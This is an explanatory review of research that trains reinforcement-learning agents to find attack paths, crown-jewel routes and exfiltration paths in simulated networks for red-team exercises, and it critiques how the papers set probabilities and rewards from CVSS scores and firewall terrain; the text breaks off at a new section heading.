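# Reinforcement learning for attack-path discovery in red-team exercises

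## What is attack-path discovery, and why use reinforcement learning for it?

Attack-path discovery is the search for sequences of steps an intruder could take through a computer network to reach a goal, such as a payroll database or an exit point for stolen data. Security teams look for these paths, often by hand, so that they can close them before an intruder uses them. Since 2021, a group at Deloitte and Virginia Tech has used reinforcement learning to train software agents for this search. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The agents practise on a model of a network and propose paths for people to examine, without breaking into live systems.

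### Penetration tests and red teams

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. It goes further than port scanning, the routine check of which network ports a machine leaves open. *Using Cyber Terrain in Reinforcement Learning for Penetration Testing* (Gangupantulu, Cody and colleagues, 2021) borrows a comparison in which scanning is like studying a house through binoculars, while a penetration test is like sending someone in. In a red-team exercise, one group of people, the red team, plays the attacker and another, the blue team, defends, so the organisation also learns whether its defenders notice the attack.

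A scanner lists flaws one machine at a time, while an attack path shows which of those flaws an intruder could chain together, and so which to repair first. Wang, Kakkar and colleagues (2024) present this as their agent's benefit to the blue team in *Discovering Command and Control Channels Using Reinforcement Learning*.

Finding attack paths by hand is slow and requires scarce experts. *NASimJax* (2026), which describes a simulator for training penetration-testing agents, calls the work "laborious and expensive" because an expert has to think many steps ahead, compare ways in and adapt to each new network. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Modeling Framework for Automated Penetration Testing*, describe it as complex, slow and dependent on the tester's expertise. Both descriptions are researchers' explanations of why they did the work, not measurements.

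### An invented network and its attack graph

A host is any machine on a network with its own address, such as a laptop, a server or a printer. Hosts that share a block of addresses form a subnet and can usually reach one another directly. A firewall between subnets, or between a subnet and the internet, allows some traffic and blocks the rest. A service is a program on a host that accepts connections from other machines, for instance to deliver web pages or email. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the owner did not intend. A pivot is a host that an attacker controls and uses to reach machines they could not reach before.

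A hypothetical firm has five hosts in three subnets. Firewalls separate the internet from the edge subnet, the edge from the office subnet, and the office from the core subnet.

| Host | Subnet | Service | Machines that can connect to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | Edge | Web pages | Any machine on the internet |
| Print server | Office | Printing | Web server, workstation |
| Workstation | Office | File sharing | Web server, print server |
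| Backup server | Core | Backups | Workstation, payroll database |
| Payroll database | Core | Salary records | Print server, backup server |

Nobody on the internet can connect directly to the payroll database. Suppose, though, that every service in the table has a vulnerability. An intruder could then take over the web server, move on to the print server, and use that as a pivot to reach the database, because the firewall lets the print server connect to the database to print payslips. *Crown Jewels Analysis using Reinforcement Learning with Attack Graphs* (Gangupantulu, Cody et al., 2021) also uses a print server as an example of a machine that companies underrate. Its failure would hardly disturb the business, yet it may be one or two steps from something vital.

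Draw each host as a dot and each possible attack step as an arrow, and the drawing is an attack graph. An attack path is one route along the arrows from a starting point to a goal. Even this little firm has four routes from the web server to the payroll database that never visit a host twice:

- through the print server;
- through the workstation and the backup server;
- through the workstation and then the print server;
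- through the print server, the workstation and the backup server.

A person can find those by eye, but nobody can do so on a network of a thousand hosts, where even storing the possibilities becomes a problem. Early attack graphs had a separate dot, or vertex, for each condition the network could be in. If each host is either under the attacker's control or not, five hosts have 32 combinations, and 26 hosts, the size of one network that the Deloitte and Virginia Tech group used, have about 67 million. *A Layered Reference Model for Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Cody, 2022) describes how later generators slowed this growth by assuming that an attacker never loses a privilege once gained, and by letting a vertex stand for a vulnerability instead of a host. A vertex can also be a means of movement, such as an open login session. An attack graph with 955 vertices therefore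 may not describe 955 hosts, which matters when comparing the sizes that these papers report.

### How an agent learns a path

Reinforcement learning needs the search in a particular form, the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For the invented firm, a state could record which hosts the attacker has discovered and taken over. An action would be a scan of one host or an attack on it. The transition probability is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′:

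P(s, a, s′) = Pr(next state is s′ | state is s, action is a)

For example, an attack on the print server might succeed six times in ten and otherwise leave the attacker in the same position. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action, say 100 for reaching the payroll database and 0 before that. The researchers take the initial numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard for rating the severity of vulnerabilities. They then adjust them for cyber terrain, meaning features such as firewalls, treated as a military planner treats ground. An MDP also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which a real intruder does not. The researchers accepted that simplification because the more realistic partially observable MDP (POMDP) had not scaled to large networks.

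The agent's task is to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which in general assigns each action a probability:

π(a | s) = Pr(action is a | state is s)

A good policy earns a high total reward over a whole attempt, with later rewards counting for less. From time t onward the discounted reward is

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Take γ = 0.9 and start from the web server. If no step fails, the two-step route through the print server is worth 90 points, and the three-step route through the workstation and the backup server is worth 81. Discounting by itself thus favours short paths.

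Steps do fail, however, so the agent needs an average. The action-value function gives the discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards:

Qπ(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

If attacks on the print server usually failed, the longer route could have the higher value. An agent with the best achievable Q for every state and action could find a path from start to goal by choosing the action with the highest Q in each state.

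The studies use three standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) trains a neural network to estimate Q. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains a policy, the actor, alongside a critic that predicts how much reward each state should bring. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that did better than the critic predicted. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is an actor-critic method that limits how far a single update can change the policy. Without that limit, one bad update can badly damage the policy, and the agent then learns from the poor experience that policy produces.

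### The case for learning

One reason to use reinforcement learning is that it needs no archive of past attacks. In the cyber-terrain paper, Gangupantulu and colleagues point out that a program that learns from recorded network activity depends on people to collect and clean the records. Their agent instead learns by acting on the attack graph. It took 850,000 training steps, which nobody would allow on a working company network. Wang and colleagues add in their 2025 review that real networks are costly to train on and never present exactly the same situation twice. Researchers therefore train agents on models of networks.

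Cody's argument is more theoretical. A tester wants a small set of realistic paths, so generating every possible path and then searching among them solves a much larger problem than necessary. An agent that explored the network model directly could avoid this. The argument supports that design more than the one in both of the group's 2021 papers, which generated an attack graph first and then trained the agent on it.

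The method is also easy to redirect, because the same algorithm learns a different task when the starting point, the goal or the rewards change. Most of the research in this line consists of reward engineering, which means choosing the rewards by hand. Reward engineering partly addresses a problem that *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) describes: meaningful results in cyber operations arrive only after long chains of preparatory actions, so an agent struggles to work out which early action deserved the credit. Smaller rewards along the way help, but they also make the agent's preferred path depend on what its designers chose to reward, which is a reason for caution about every result in this literature. Classical planners, which search a fully described model for a sequence of actions, are an older alternative.

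### Four tasks

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has practised crown-jewel analysis since the late 2000s, long before these agents existed. MITRE's *Identify Critical Assets* defines it as "a process for identifying those cyber assets that are most critical" to an organisation's objectives and purpose. Kertzner, Carter and Hahn (2022), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, describe how experts work down from the organisation's mission to the tasks that support it, then to the functions those tasks need, and finally to the devices that provide the functions. This produces a list of devices whose failure could make the mission fail.

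Gangupantulu and colleagues choose the crown jewels by human judgement, then use reinforcement learning to find ways of getting close to them. The agent's goal is to reach any vertex within two steps of the jewel, and the researchers train agents from many starting points to compare ways in. In the invented firm, the jewel would be the payroll database, and the print server would be one place an attacker might want to control first.

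Exfiltration runs in the opposite direction. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system" (quoted in OpenSSF's glossary entry *Exfiltration*, 2025). *Discovering Exfiltration Paths Using Reinforcement Learning with Attack Graphs* (Cody, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) paraphrases the same NIST publication as describing movement "within a network". This small difference fits the paper's model, which covers the part of the journey inside the network. The attacker already holds a host deep in the network, and the agent succeeds when it gains full control of any one of several machines connected to the internet. The model does not include the data transfer itself. *Enhancing Exfiltration Path Analysis Using Reinforcement Learning* (Rishu, Kakkar and colleagues, 2023) later added it, with an amount of data to send and a preferred protocol.

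*Exposing Surveillance Detection Routes via Reinforcement Learning, Attack Graphs, and Cyber Terrain* (Huang, Cody and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "surveillance detection route" for a path that gathers information about a network while limiting the risk of being noticed. The agent has to learn which services run on a target host and discover as many services elsewhere as it can, and it receives a penalty for touching hosts that are likely to have strong defences. An agent that reaches the target quickly but learns little along the way scores poorly, whereas learning little would not matter in the other tasks.

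Command and control (C2) is the communication between malware inside a network and the people directing it from outside. Wang and colleagues at Deloitte and Virginia Tech model a whole campaign in three stages: the attacker infects hosts, contacts a server on the internet, and sends data out to it. An attack succeeds only if all three stages finish within a given time, so it matters when the agent acts as well as where. The agent tries to maximise the number of valuable hosts whose data gets out.

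### From one path to whole campaigns

Agents in the first studies had simpler tasks. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Graph Analysis*, Yousefi, Mtetwa and colleagues (2018) used a graph with 44 vertices and 43 edges, according to Cody's survey table. If that graph was connected, it had exactly one route between any two points, which left the agent very little to choose. In *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, Schwartz and Kurniawati (2019) built the Network Attack Simulator and tested agents on up to 50 machines. Most of the work up to 2020 involved the same kind of problem, getting from one point to another, which Cody's table labels "pathing".

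The Deloitte and Virginia Tech group published its first paper in this area, the cyber-terrain paper, in August 2021. It was still a pathing study, but it introduced the idea of including an attacker's practical concerns in the probabilities and rewards, and the later tasks developed from that idea.

| Date | Paper | Task | Size of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Gangupantulu and colleagues | One point to another, with firewalls as terrain | 955 vertices, 2,350 edges |
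| August 2021 | Gangupantulu and colleagues | Crown-jewel analysis | 1,617 vertices, 4,331 edges |
| January 2022 | Cody and colleagues | Exfiltration paths | 26 hosts |
| November 2022 | Huang and colleagues | Surveillance detection routes | Same network framework as January 2022 |
| October 2023 | Rishu and colleagues | Exfiltration with data volume and protocol | 56 hosts and 1,444 hosts |
| January 2024 | Wang and colleagues | Command and control | Over 1,400 hosts |

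The cyber-terrain paper describes its network as at least ten times larger than any before it, but its own table of earlier work includes a graph of 109 vertices, about a ninth of its 955. The table also includes a network of 300 hosts, which can't be compared with a count of vertices. The models did not grow steadily, either. The first exfiltration study had only 26 hosts, and even at that size DQN, the algorithm used in both 2021 papers, failed to settle on a solution. The study used A2C instead, and the group's later studies adopted PPO.

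In later work by others, *DYNAS* (2026) applies a hierarchical form of reinforcement learning, which splits a problem into levels, to penetration tests of changing networks, and *NASimJax* trains agents across many generated networks to help them cope with unfamiliar ones. The field remains small next to its defensive counterpart. In a survey cited by the 2026 red-teaming framework, Shahriar and colleagues covered more than 160 papers on AI agents in security and found eight that used reinforcement learning or the related method of learning from preferences. The field has also stayed mostly in simulation. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review, identified only one case in which researchers had moved an attacking agent from a simulator to an emulated network, which imitates real machines more closely. Cody and colleagues present their exfiltration method as a tool to make human operators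 more efficient and acknowledge that it "does not automate exfiltration entirely."

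## How does a scanned network become states, probabilities and rewards?

The conversion takes several steps, and people choose numbers by hand at most of them. Someone first collects data on which machines exist, what software they run, and which connections the firewalls allow. A program turns that data into either an attack graph or a description of each host. The researchers then attach a success probability and a reward to each attack step, adjust both for firewalls and other terrain, and fix a starting point and a goal.

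Cody divides the later steps into four layers. A generic MDP holds the value and difficulty of exploiting each vulnerability. A terrain MDP adds network features that slow an attacker, an adversary MDP restricts the actions to those a particular attacker could take, and a task MDP sets the goal. The higher layers depend less on what a scan could find and more on expert judgement, which Cody thinks makes the model's connection to the real network "tenuous".

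### Graphs built from rules

Both of the group's 2021 papers used MulVAL, an open-source program that works out attack steps by logic. According to *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021), it takes its facts from network scanners and public vulnerability databases. People write the possible attacks as rules, each with preconditions and a consequence. One rule might be that if an attacker can reach a service over the network, and the service has a flaw that can be exploited remotely, the attacker can run programs on that machine. That consequence can satisfy a precondition of another rule, and MulVAL keeps applying the rules until nothing new follows.

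The graph therefore has vertices for rules as well as for what the attacker has gained. In *Automated Penetration Testing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Beuran and Tan (2020) applied MulVAL to a company network with just a web server, a file server and a workstation, and the graph had 44 vertices. The path their agent chose across the three machines visits 15 vertices, of which eight are conditions, such as "the attacker can run programs on the web server", and the seven in between are rules.

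Gangupantulu and colleagues turned such a graph directly into an MDP, making each vertex a state and each outgoing edge an action. Their network of 122 hosts became 955 states, nearly eight per host, so a "hop" in their results is as often a step of reasoning as a move between machines. In their crown-jewel study, the most visited vertex for every jewel was a rule about login sessions.

A rule may need several preconditions at once, but in this translation the agent occupies one vertex at a time and has no record of the others. This is harmless when the others are fixed facts about the network, such as an open port. But if two preconditions each require an attack, the agent could apply the rule after completing only one attack, and neither 2021 paper explains how the model prevents this.

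### Hosts described by vectors

From 2022 the group replaced the attack graph with network models, which describe each host by a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In the exfiltration study, Cody and colleagues recorded whether each host was discovered, reachable or compromised, along with its address, operating system, services and processes. The vectors for all hosts together form one state. An action is one of six kinds of scan, exploit or privilege escalation, aimed at a particular host, and it fails if the host lacks the required configuration. In the command-and-control study, Wang and colleagues added entries for the hosts with valuable data, including how much of that data remained to be sent.

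The number of possible states is enormous. Schwartz and Kurniawati, in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, let each service on each machine be present, absent or unknown to the attacker. With E services and M machines, the number of states grows as

3^(E × M)

The invented firm, with five hosts and five kinds of service, has about 847 billion possible states. They don't have to be listed, because a neural network takes the state vector as input and estimates values even for states it has not encountered. The simulator loaded a description of 1,000 machines with 1,000 possible services in under four seconds on a laptop.

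An attack graph, by contrast, has to exist before training starts, so its growth matters a great deal. Cody's 2022 table compares five ways of generating one. The growth rates omit constant factors and show only how the work increases with the number of hosts, n. The third column follows from the second.

| Method | Growth with n hosts | Effect of doubling the hosts | Are vertices hosts? |
|---|---|---|---|
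| State enumeration | 2ⁿ | Squares the work | Yes |
| Scenario graphs | 2ⁿ | Squares the work | Partially |
| Topological vulnerability analysis | n³ | 8 times the work | No |
| MulVAL | n² | 4 times the work | No |
| NetSPA | n log n | Slightly more than twice the work | Sometimes |

Hu and colleagues put the complexity of building a graph with MulVAL between O(n²) and O(n³), which they considered reasonable for companies with tens of hosts. But a compact graph can still contain an exponential number of separate paths, so listing them all, as Hu and colleagues did, may bring back the exponential growth that MulVAL avoided.

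Cody objects to what MulVAL leaves out more than to its speed. Run to completion, it produces only the paths that break a chosen security property, which biases the model towards particular attacks and attackers. A network model is a more general template that researchers can adapt without regenerating anything. In 2022, Cody called the scalability of full network models "dubious" but was no more confident in MulVAL's scalability. Two years later, the group's study of 1,444 hosts partly addressed the doubt about network models, at least in simulation.

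### Where the 1,444 hosts came from

A script generated that synthetic network from public statistics. Wang and colleagues at Deloitte and Virginia Tech describe it as generated from real-world data, which could wrongly suggest a scan of a large company.

1. The researchers set the approximate number of addresses and subnets, and the script filled in the details at random. The result was 101 subnets with between 3 and 50 hosts each.
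2. For each host, the script drew a random number of open ports. It chose the ports using a list published with Nmap, a port scanner, of how often each port is open. The researchers had sorted the ports into four bands, from those open more than 10% of the time to those open less than 0.5% of the time.
3. It assigned software to the ports using 24 hours of data from Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. The data gave the probability of each combination of service and technology on a given port.
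4. It wrote firewall rules by comparing subnets. Subnets with the same services could exchange any traffic, those with some services in common could use the matching ports, and those with nothing in common could not communicate.
5. It looked up known vulnerabilities for each piece of software, attached their CVSS ratings, and marked which hosts ran security products.

The individual components are real, but the network built from them may not resemble any company's. Shodan finds devices reachable from the internet, while most of a company's machines sit behind firewalls and may run quite different software. The script also draws each host separately, whereas companies tend to install the same software on many machines. For this reason, Schwartz and Kurniawati used a statistical method in 2019 to make the machines in their generated networks resemble one another.

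The choice of ports also looks distorted. According to the paper, a random number between 0 and 1 selects the band. If every value is equally likely, 90% of draws fall in the top band, which runs from 0.1 to 1. The most common ports would then dominate the network.

The firewall rule is the least realistic part. Machines in a company often need to communicate because they do different jobs. The invented firm's shortest attack path depends on one such connection, from the print server to the payroll database. Under the script's rule, the office and core subnets would have no service in common, so the firewall would block that connection and the path would disappear.

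Researchers have good reason to invent networks, because security and privacy concerns keep real network data scarce. Wang and colleagues, who explain this in their 2025 review, responded by publishing another generated dataset with the code that produced it. The group's smaller exfiltration network, with 26 hosts, came from a security expert following recommended practice. Gangupantulu and colleagues do not give the origin of their 122 hosts.

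### Turning severity ratings into an MDP

CVSS rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. This base score combines two sub-scores, one for how easy the flaw is to exploit and one for how much damage results. The complexity of the attack is one of the ingredients of the exploitability sub-score. In the cyber-terrain paper, Gangupantulu and colleagues used complexity to set the chance of success:

P(s, a, s′) = 0.9 if the complexity of s′ is low, 0.6 if medium, 0.3 if high

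If the action fails, the agent stays where it was. For a successful step, the reward is

R(s′) = base score + exploitability score / 10

A flaw with a base score of 5 and an exploitability score of 10 would earn 6 points, and reaching the goal earns 100. Neither 2021 paper gives a probability for vertices without a CVSS rating, such as rules, although such vertices make up a large part of the graph.

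Both papers credit the three probabilities to Hu and colleagues, but the 2020 paper defines transition probabilities only in general terms and gives them no values. It also calculates rewards differently, multiplying the base score by a tenth of the exploitability score instead of adding the two. Hu's (2021) master's thesis, also titled *Automated Penetration Testing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the multiplication.

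| | Hu and colleagues, 2020 | Gangupantulu and colleagues, 2021 | Cody and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | No values given | 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3 | 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3 |
| Reward for a vulnerability | Base × exploitability / 10 | Base + exploitability / 10 | Base + exploitability / 10 |
| Reward for the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Other rewards | 1.5 for running code or accessing files | Rising rewards along one path; −1 for dead ends | −1 for every step |

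Adding a flaw's base and exploitability scores instead of multiplying them can reverse the agent's preference. Suppose one flaw has a base score of 6.2 but is hard to exploit, with an exploitability score of 1.9, and another has scores of 5 and 10. With exploitability divided by ten, multiplication gives them about 1.2 and 5 points, which strongly favors the easy flaw, while addition gives about 6.4 and 6, which favors the hard one. Hu and colleagues wanted exploitability to weight severity, but in the sum it contributes at most one point.

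The researchers may have chosen the probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 themselves or taken them from another source. Schwartz and Kurniawati had earlier used 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, following another group. Their text as printed gives 0.2 to low complexity and 0.8 to high, which would make the easiest attacks the least likely to work. The order is probably a mistake. Neither set comes from a count of how often attacks succeeded.

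### Severity is not a chance of success

A more basic problem than the origin of these probabilities is that complexity describes the conditions an attack depends on, not how often it succeeds. Schwartz and Kurniawati describe it as reflecting how hard it is to find an exploitable machine, how likely the exploit is to work, and how much skill it needs.

Those meanings have different consequences when an attack fails. Under the MDP, each attempt is a fresh draw, so ten attempts at a 0.3 step succeed with probability

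1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

If 0.3 instead means that three machines in ten have the flaw in a form the attacker can use, then ten attempts on the same machine still have only a 30% chance that any of them succeeds. This reading is often more accurate. Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* that exploits for known flaws work only on particular versions of a service. An agent trained on the MDP learns to keep retrying an exploit, even though a tester with the wrong exploit would fail every time.

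The levels have also changed. "Low, medium and high" belong to version 2 of CVSS. Version 3, which appeared in 2015, has only low and high attack complexity, and it moved required user actions, such as opening a file, into a separate rating. Version 4, from 2023, keeps the two levels and adds a rating for conditions that must already be present on the target. The 2021 papers use version 3's term, "attack complexity", with version 2's three levels. Their rule would never produce 0.6 if applied to newer ratings, and it could give 0.9 to an attack that needed a user's help.

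The reward formula has a similar problem. The exploitability score goes up to 10 in CVSS version 2 but only to 3.9 in version 3, so the same formula weights exploitability differently depending on which version the database supplies.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) could not replace the 0.9 in the transition function. FIRST, the organisation that also maintains CVSS, publishes EPSS, which uses data on observed attacks to estimate the probability that someone, somewhere, will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. That estimate can be checked against later events, but the 0.9 is the probability that an exploit works when tried, and an attacker may ignore a flaw that would work every time. EPSS could help a model represent which flaws attackers are likely to try, but not whether defenders would notice.

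Another difficulty is that success on one step can depend on success on another. An attacker who has defeated one machine's configuration can probably defeat every machine set up the same way. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) covers 38 papers that extended MulVAL, including one that turned CVSS scores into probabilities and then modelled the dependence between vulnerabilities. The reinforcement-learning papers adopted the CVSS-based probabilities but did not model the dependence.

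Cody and colleagues warn in the exfiltration paper that CVSS scores measure severity rather than risk, that scores for single flaws do not extend to whole paths, and that an attacker's risk is mostly the risk of detection. Cody adds that a model built only from vulnerability databases is biased towards known vulnerabilities. The researchers still base the probabilities on CVSS scores, but they use terrain to guide the agent's behaviour.

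How much do the three probabilities affect what the agent learns? On their own, not much. Consider a step that leads straight to the goal, with a reward of 100. If p is the chance of success at each attempt, the discounted value of the step is

100 × p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With the exfiltration study's discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward from retrying until success is 99.9 for a low-complexity step and 97.7 for a high-complexity one. Retrying reduces the reward so little that an attack a third as likely to succeed on each attempt is worth only about 2% less. Errors in the success probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 may therefore have little effect on the choice of path, but CVSS complexity also adds very little realism.

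### Rewards along a path already found

Gangupantulu and colleagues gave the agent more guidance than the CVSS scores provide. Before training, they looked for a path from the start to the goal using depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it goes before trying another. They then assigned rewards that rose linearly along the path they found, from 0.01 at the start to 100 at the goal. The agent also lost a point for entering a dead end.

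Rewarding the agent before it reaches the goal is understandable, since it learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end. But these rewards encourage it to follow the first path that a depth-first search finds, which may be neither the shortest nor the most likely.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when extra rewards are safe. Suppose each state s has a number Φ(s), called its potential, that represents how promising it is. For a move from s to s′, the safe bonus is

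F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains a bonus when it moves to a more promising state and loses that bonus if it leaves. When the discounted bonuses are added up over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel. If the goal has potential 0, only −Φ(start) remains, which is the same for every route, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any bonus without this form, there is some MDP in which it changes the best policy. One of their examples was an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a destination. Its designers rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles.

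The depth-first rewards lack the subtraction. In the invented firm, suppose the search happens to find the longest route to the payroll database, through the print server, the workstation and the backup server. Those three hosts would then be worth 25, 50 and 75 points. With γ = 0.9, no failures and no CVSS rewards, the four routes have these values:

| Route from the web server to the database | Reward at the goal only | With depth-first rewards | With a safe bonus |
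|---|---|---|---|
| Print server | 90 | 115 | 90 |
| Workstation, backup server | 81 | 198.5 | 81 |
| Workstation, print server | 81 | 153.5 | 81 |
| Print server, workstation, backup server | 72.9 | 203.7 | 72.9 |

The worst route now ranks best only because the search found it first. The last column uses the same numbers as potentials, which restores the original ranking, so the numbers could have guided the agent without changing how the routes rank.

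Cody raises a related danger in the 2022 paper. An agent rewarded for passing through a network switch unnoticed may loop through hosts it has already exploited to pass the switch again. Depth-first rewards encourage the same behaviour wherever the graph lets the agent return to a vertex and collect the reward again.

Hu and colleagues instead used depth-first search to list every path to the goal and condense the graph into a small table of each path's total score. Their agent learned to pick the best path 86% of the time, but a program that looked up the largest total in the table would have been right every time. The result therefore doesn't show that the task required learning.

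The crown-jewel study kept the rising rewards. When Cody and colleagues restated the same MDP in the exfiltration paper, they omitted those rewards and described a penalty of 1 point per step, which favours short paths in general rather than one particular path. The objection therefore applies more to the two 2021 studies than to the later ones.

### Firewalls as obstacles

The group's main addition to this method is terrain. Military planners consider five aspects of terrain: observation and fields of fire, avenues of approach, key terrain, obstacles, and cover and concealment. The cyber-terrain paper uses one of these, treating firewalls as obstacles, and tries two ways of representing them in the MDP.

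The first lowers the reward. If a firewall affects a state, the agent's reward there changes by k, which depends on the protocol that the firewall blocks:

k = 0.8w for FTP, 0.6w for SMTP, 0.4w for HTTP, 0.2w for SSH

FTP transfers files, SMTP carries email, HTTP carries web pages, and SSH gives remote access to a machine. The number w, which is zero or negative, sets the overall strength of the firewall penalty. All the published results use w = −2, so the penalty is 1.6 points for an FTP firewall and 0.4 for an SSH firewall.

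The second way lowers the chance of success, by multiplying it by two factors:

P(s, a, s′) × k₁ × k₂

If there is a firewall, k₁ is 0.01 and k₂ is 0.2 for FTP, 0.4 for SMTP, 0.6 for HTTP and 0.8 for SSH. Both factors are 1 if there is no firewall.

Take a low-complexity step behind an FTP firewall. Its probability is

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0018

The expected number of attempts is 1 divided by this probability, or about 556. Without the firewall it would be 1.1. Even behind an SSH firewall, the agent would need about 139 attempts on average.

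Since k₂ is never greater than 1, it can only make a firewall harder to cross, so it does not counterbalance k₁ for high-value targets as the paper says it does.

With the settings used here, the two methods also differ greatly in strength. By the formula above, with γ = 0.99, the FTP firewall reduces the value of a 100-point goal on its far side from 99.9 to about 15, while the reward method subtracts 1.6 points.

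MulVAL's rules already allow a network step only where one machine can connect to another, so the graph should contain no step that a firewall blocks completely. The adjustment therefore penalises crossings that the firewall permits in some form. Companies may watch their firewalls closely, but this does not seem to justify the penalty, because monitoring affects the chance of detection and not the chance that the attack works.

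Modelling a firewall as almost impassable also weakens one of the paper's arguments for MDPs. Gangupantulu and colleagues accept that an agent that can see the whole network underestimates the cost of an attack, but they regard this as the cautious choice because it tends to produce false alarms. Multiplying a probability by 0.002 to represent a firewall tends to produce missed attacks instead. If a real firewall has a mistake in its rules, the agent will learn to avoid the route that a defender would most want to know about.

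### The 122-host experiment

The researchers trained a DQN agent on three versions of the same network: one without terrain, one with reduced rewards and one with reduced probabilities.

| | Plain | Adjusted by reward | Adjusted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hops | 62 | 91 | 85 |
| Total reward | 221 | 179 | 237 |

A hop is one action, successful or not. Gangupantulu and colleagues explain the longer routes as detours around firewalls, and their drawings of the paths support this. Both adjusted agents left the plain agent's route at a vertex with a firewall, then separated from each other later. The paper gives one figure for each version, with no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 85 and 91 is due to chance. The much weaker adjustment produced the longer route, which suggests that the number of hops is a poor measure of how strongly an agent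 avoids firewalls.

The plain and probability-adjusted versions use the same rewards, so their totals, 221 and 237, can be compared. The total of 179 isn't comparable because it comes from a version in which the researchers subtracted points. As they acknowledge, the lower total reflects only the subtraction.

The agent with obstacles collected 237 points against the plain agent's 221, but this does not mean that it attacked better. Every route in the adjusted version is also open in the plain one, with the same rewards and at least as good a chance of success, so the plain agent could have taken the longer route and collected as much on average. It may have chosen the shorter one because later rewards count for less, or because its training was imperfect. The plain agent collected more per hop, at 3.6 points against 2.8.

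The totals are also hard to reconcile with the depth-first rewards. Ten vertices with rewards rising evenly to 100 would add up to about 500 points, and subtracting one point for each of 62 hops would leave about 440, well above 221. Either the depth-first path was very short, the agents mostly avoided it, or the totals follow a rule the paper does not describe. Without knowing which, readers cannot judge how much the depth-first search shaped the published routes.

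Two other findings are weaker than they seem. After 80 episodes the agents earned a high average reward, and the researchers infer that they spent most of their time close to the goal. Since rewards rise towards the goal, an agent that lingered nearby would look the same as one that made good progress. In separate runs restricted to one protocol, the agents did worse against FTP firewalls than SSH firewalls. The researchers had entered FTP as the greater obstacle, so this result shows that the numbers they entered had an effect, not that FTP firewalls are harder to pass.

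### Penalties for touching services

The exfiltration paper replaced the firewall multipliers with something closer to how an attacker thinks. Cody and colleagues reasoned that an intruder usually cannot see a host's defences but can guess at them from the services it runs. They sorted services into four categories and charged the agent for each action:

| Category of service | Exploit | Scan |
|---|---|---|
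| Authentication | −6 | −5 |
| Data | −4 | −3 |
| Security | −2 | −1 |
| Common | −2 | −1 |

If a host runs several services, the highest of their penalties applies, on the assumption that the company protects the whole machine as well as it protects the riskiest service. The penalties account for exposure without changing the chance of success, whereas the 2021 probability method combined the two.

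The ranking is still debatable. The researchers assume that security services in this network have the most protective controls. If the penalty stands for likely defences, those services should have some of the highest penalties, yet theirs are no higher than those for common services. This is perhaps because the penalties also represent the harm to the organisation if a service is compromised. A defender would reasonably care about that harm, but an attacker would not avoid a machine because of it.

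The effect of a charge depends on its size relative to the other rewards. When the goal is worth 100 points, three exploits on authentication hosts subtract 18, enough to change the agent's route. The command-and-control study kept charges of 1 to 6 but gave 1,000 points for exploiting a host and 10,000 for sending out all its data. An average attempt there took 107 steps and earned about 25,800 points. Even if every step had carried the highest charge, the total would have been 642 points, or about 2.5% of that. The agent's caution in that study came mostly from a separate and much larger penalty for being caught by a firewall.

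### Why the researchers set the numbers by hand

Gangupantulu and colleagues defend their approach as a compromise between scale and realism. Experts used to build attack models, including terrain, entirely by hand. These models were detailed but took too much work to build for large networks. Using MulVAL and CVSS automates the work but makes the models less realistic. A short list of rules, such as a multiplier for each protocol, lets a program apply an expert's judgement to thousands of edges. The researchers based the protocol multipliers on how critical each service is to a firewall in a red-team exercise.

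Cody acknowledges that reinforcement-learning researchers generally try to avoid this much reward engineering, because it is difficult and limits what an agent can achieve, but argues that a penetration test has too many requirements to express as one large reward at the end. An agent rewarded only for reaching a database has no incentive to avoid detection, prefer one kind of host or behave like a particular attacker. Someone has to supply those preferences, and there is no dataset of attackers' preferences to learn them from.

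That justifies using expert judgement, but it does not show that these particular judgements are right. One way to test how much they matter is to change them and see whether the agent's path changes. The cyber-terrain paper reports only one setting, w = −2. Cody and colleagues did better in 2022, when they multiplied the service penalties by 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 to represent bolder and more cautious attackers. But this scales all the penalties together, so the penalty for exploiting authentication is always three times the penalty for a common service, and the ranking of the services remains untested.

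## How do agents find routes to an organisation's most important systems?

In their second paper of August 2021, Gangupantulu and colleagues used the MDP they had built for firewalls to study which entry points, stepping stones and choke points matter most to an intruder targeting a crown jewel, one of an organisation's most important systems. A choke point is a place that many attack paths pass through. Their method, CJA-RL, trains many agents and compares the paths they learn.

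### Why a print server matters

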